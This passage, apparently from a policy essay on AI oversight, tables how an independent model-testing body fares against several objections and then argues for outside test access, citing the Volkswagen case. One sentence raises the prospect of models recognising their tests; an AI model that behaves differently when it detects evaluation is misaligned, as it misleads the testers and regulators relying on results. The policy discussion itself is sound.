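| Short-lived models | Weakens it | Passing results between two bodies takes time |
| Danger inside the developer | Weakens it | Whoever spots the danger may need to stop it within hours |
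| A product that is hard to define | None | Any licensing system would need a definition |
| Models that spread or come from abroad | None | Moving the testers does not make a model easier to recall |
| Free speech | Little | Courts would look mainly at how officials block a model, not at who tests it |
| Protection of large firms | Little | The cost to a newcomer depends mostly on what the rules require |

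A separate testing body could also be slow to admit that models recognised its tests, because it too would have a reputation to protect. The Volkswagen case suggests a cheaper safeguard, giving outsiders enough access to run their own tests. Before a model's release, they would need the developer's consent or a legal right of access.
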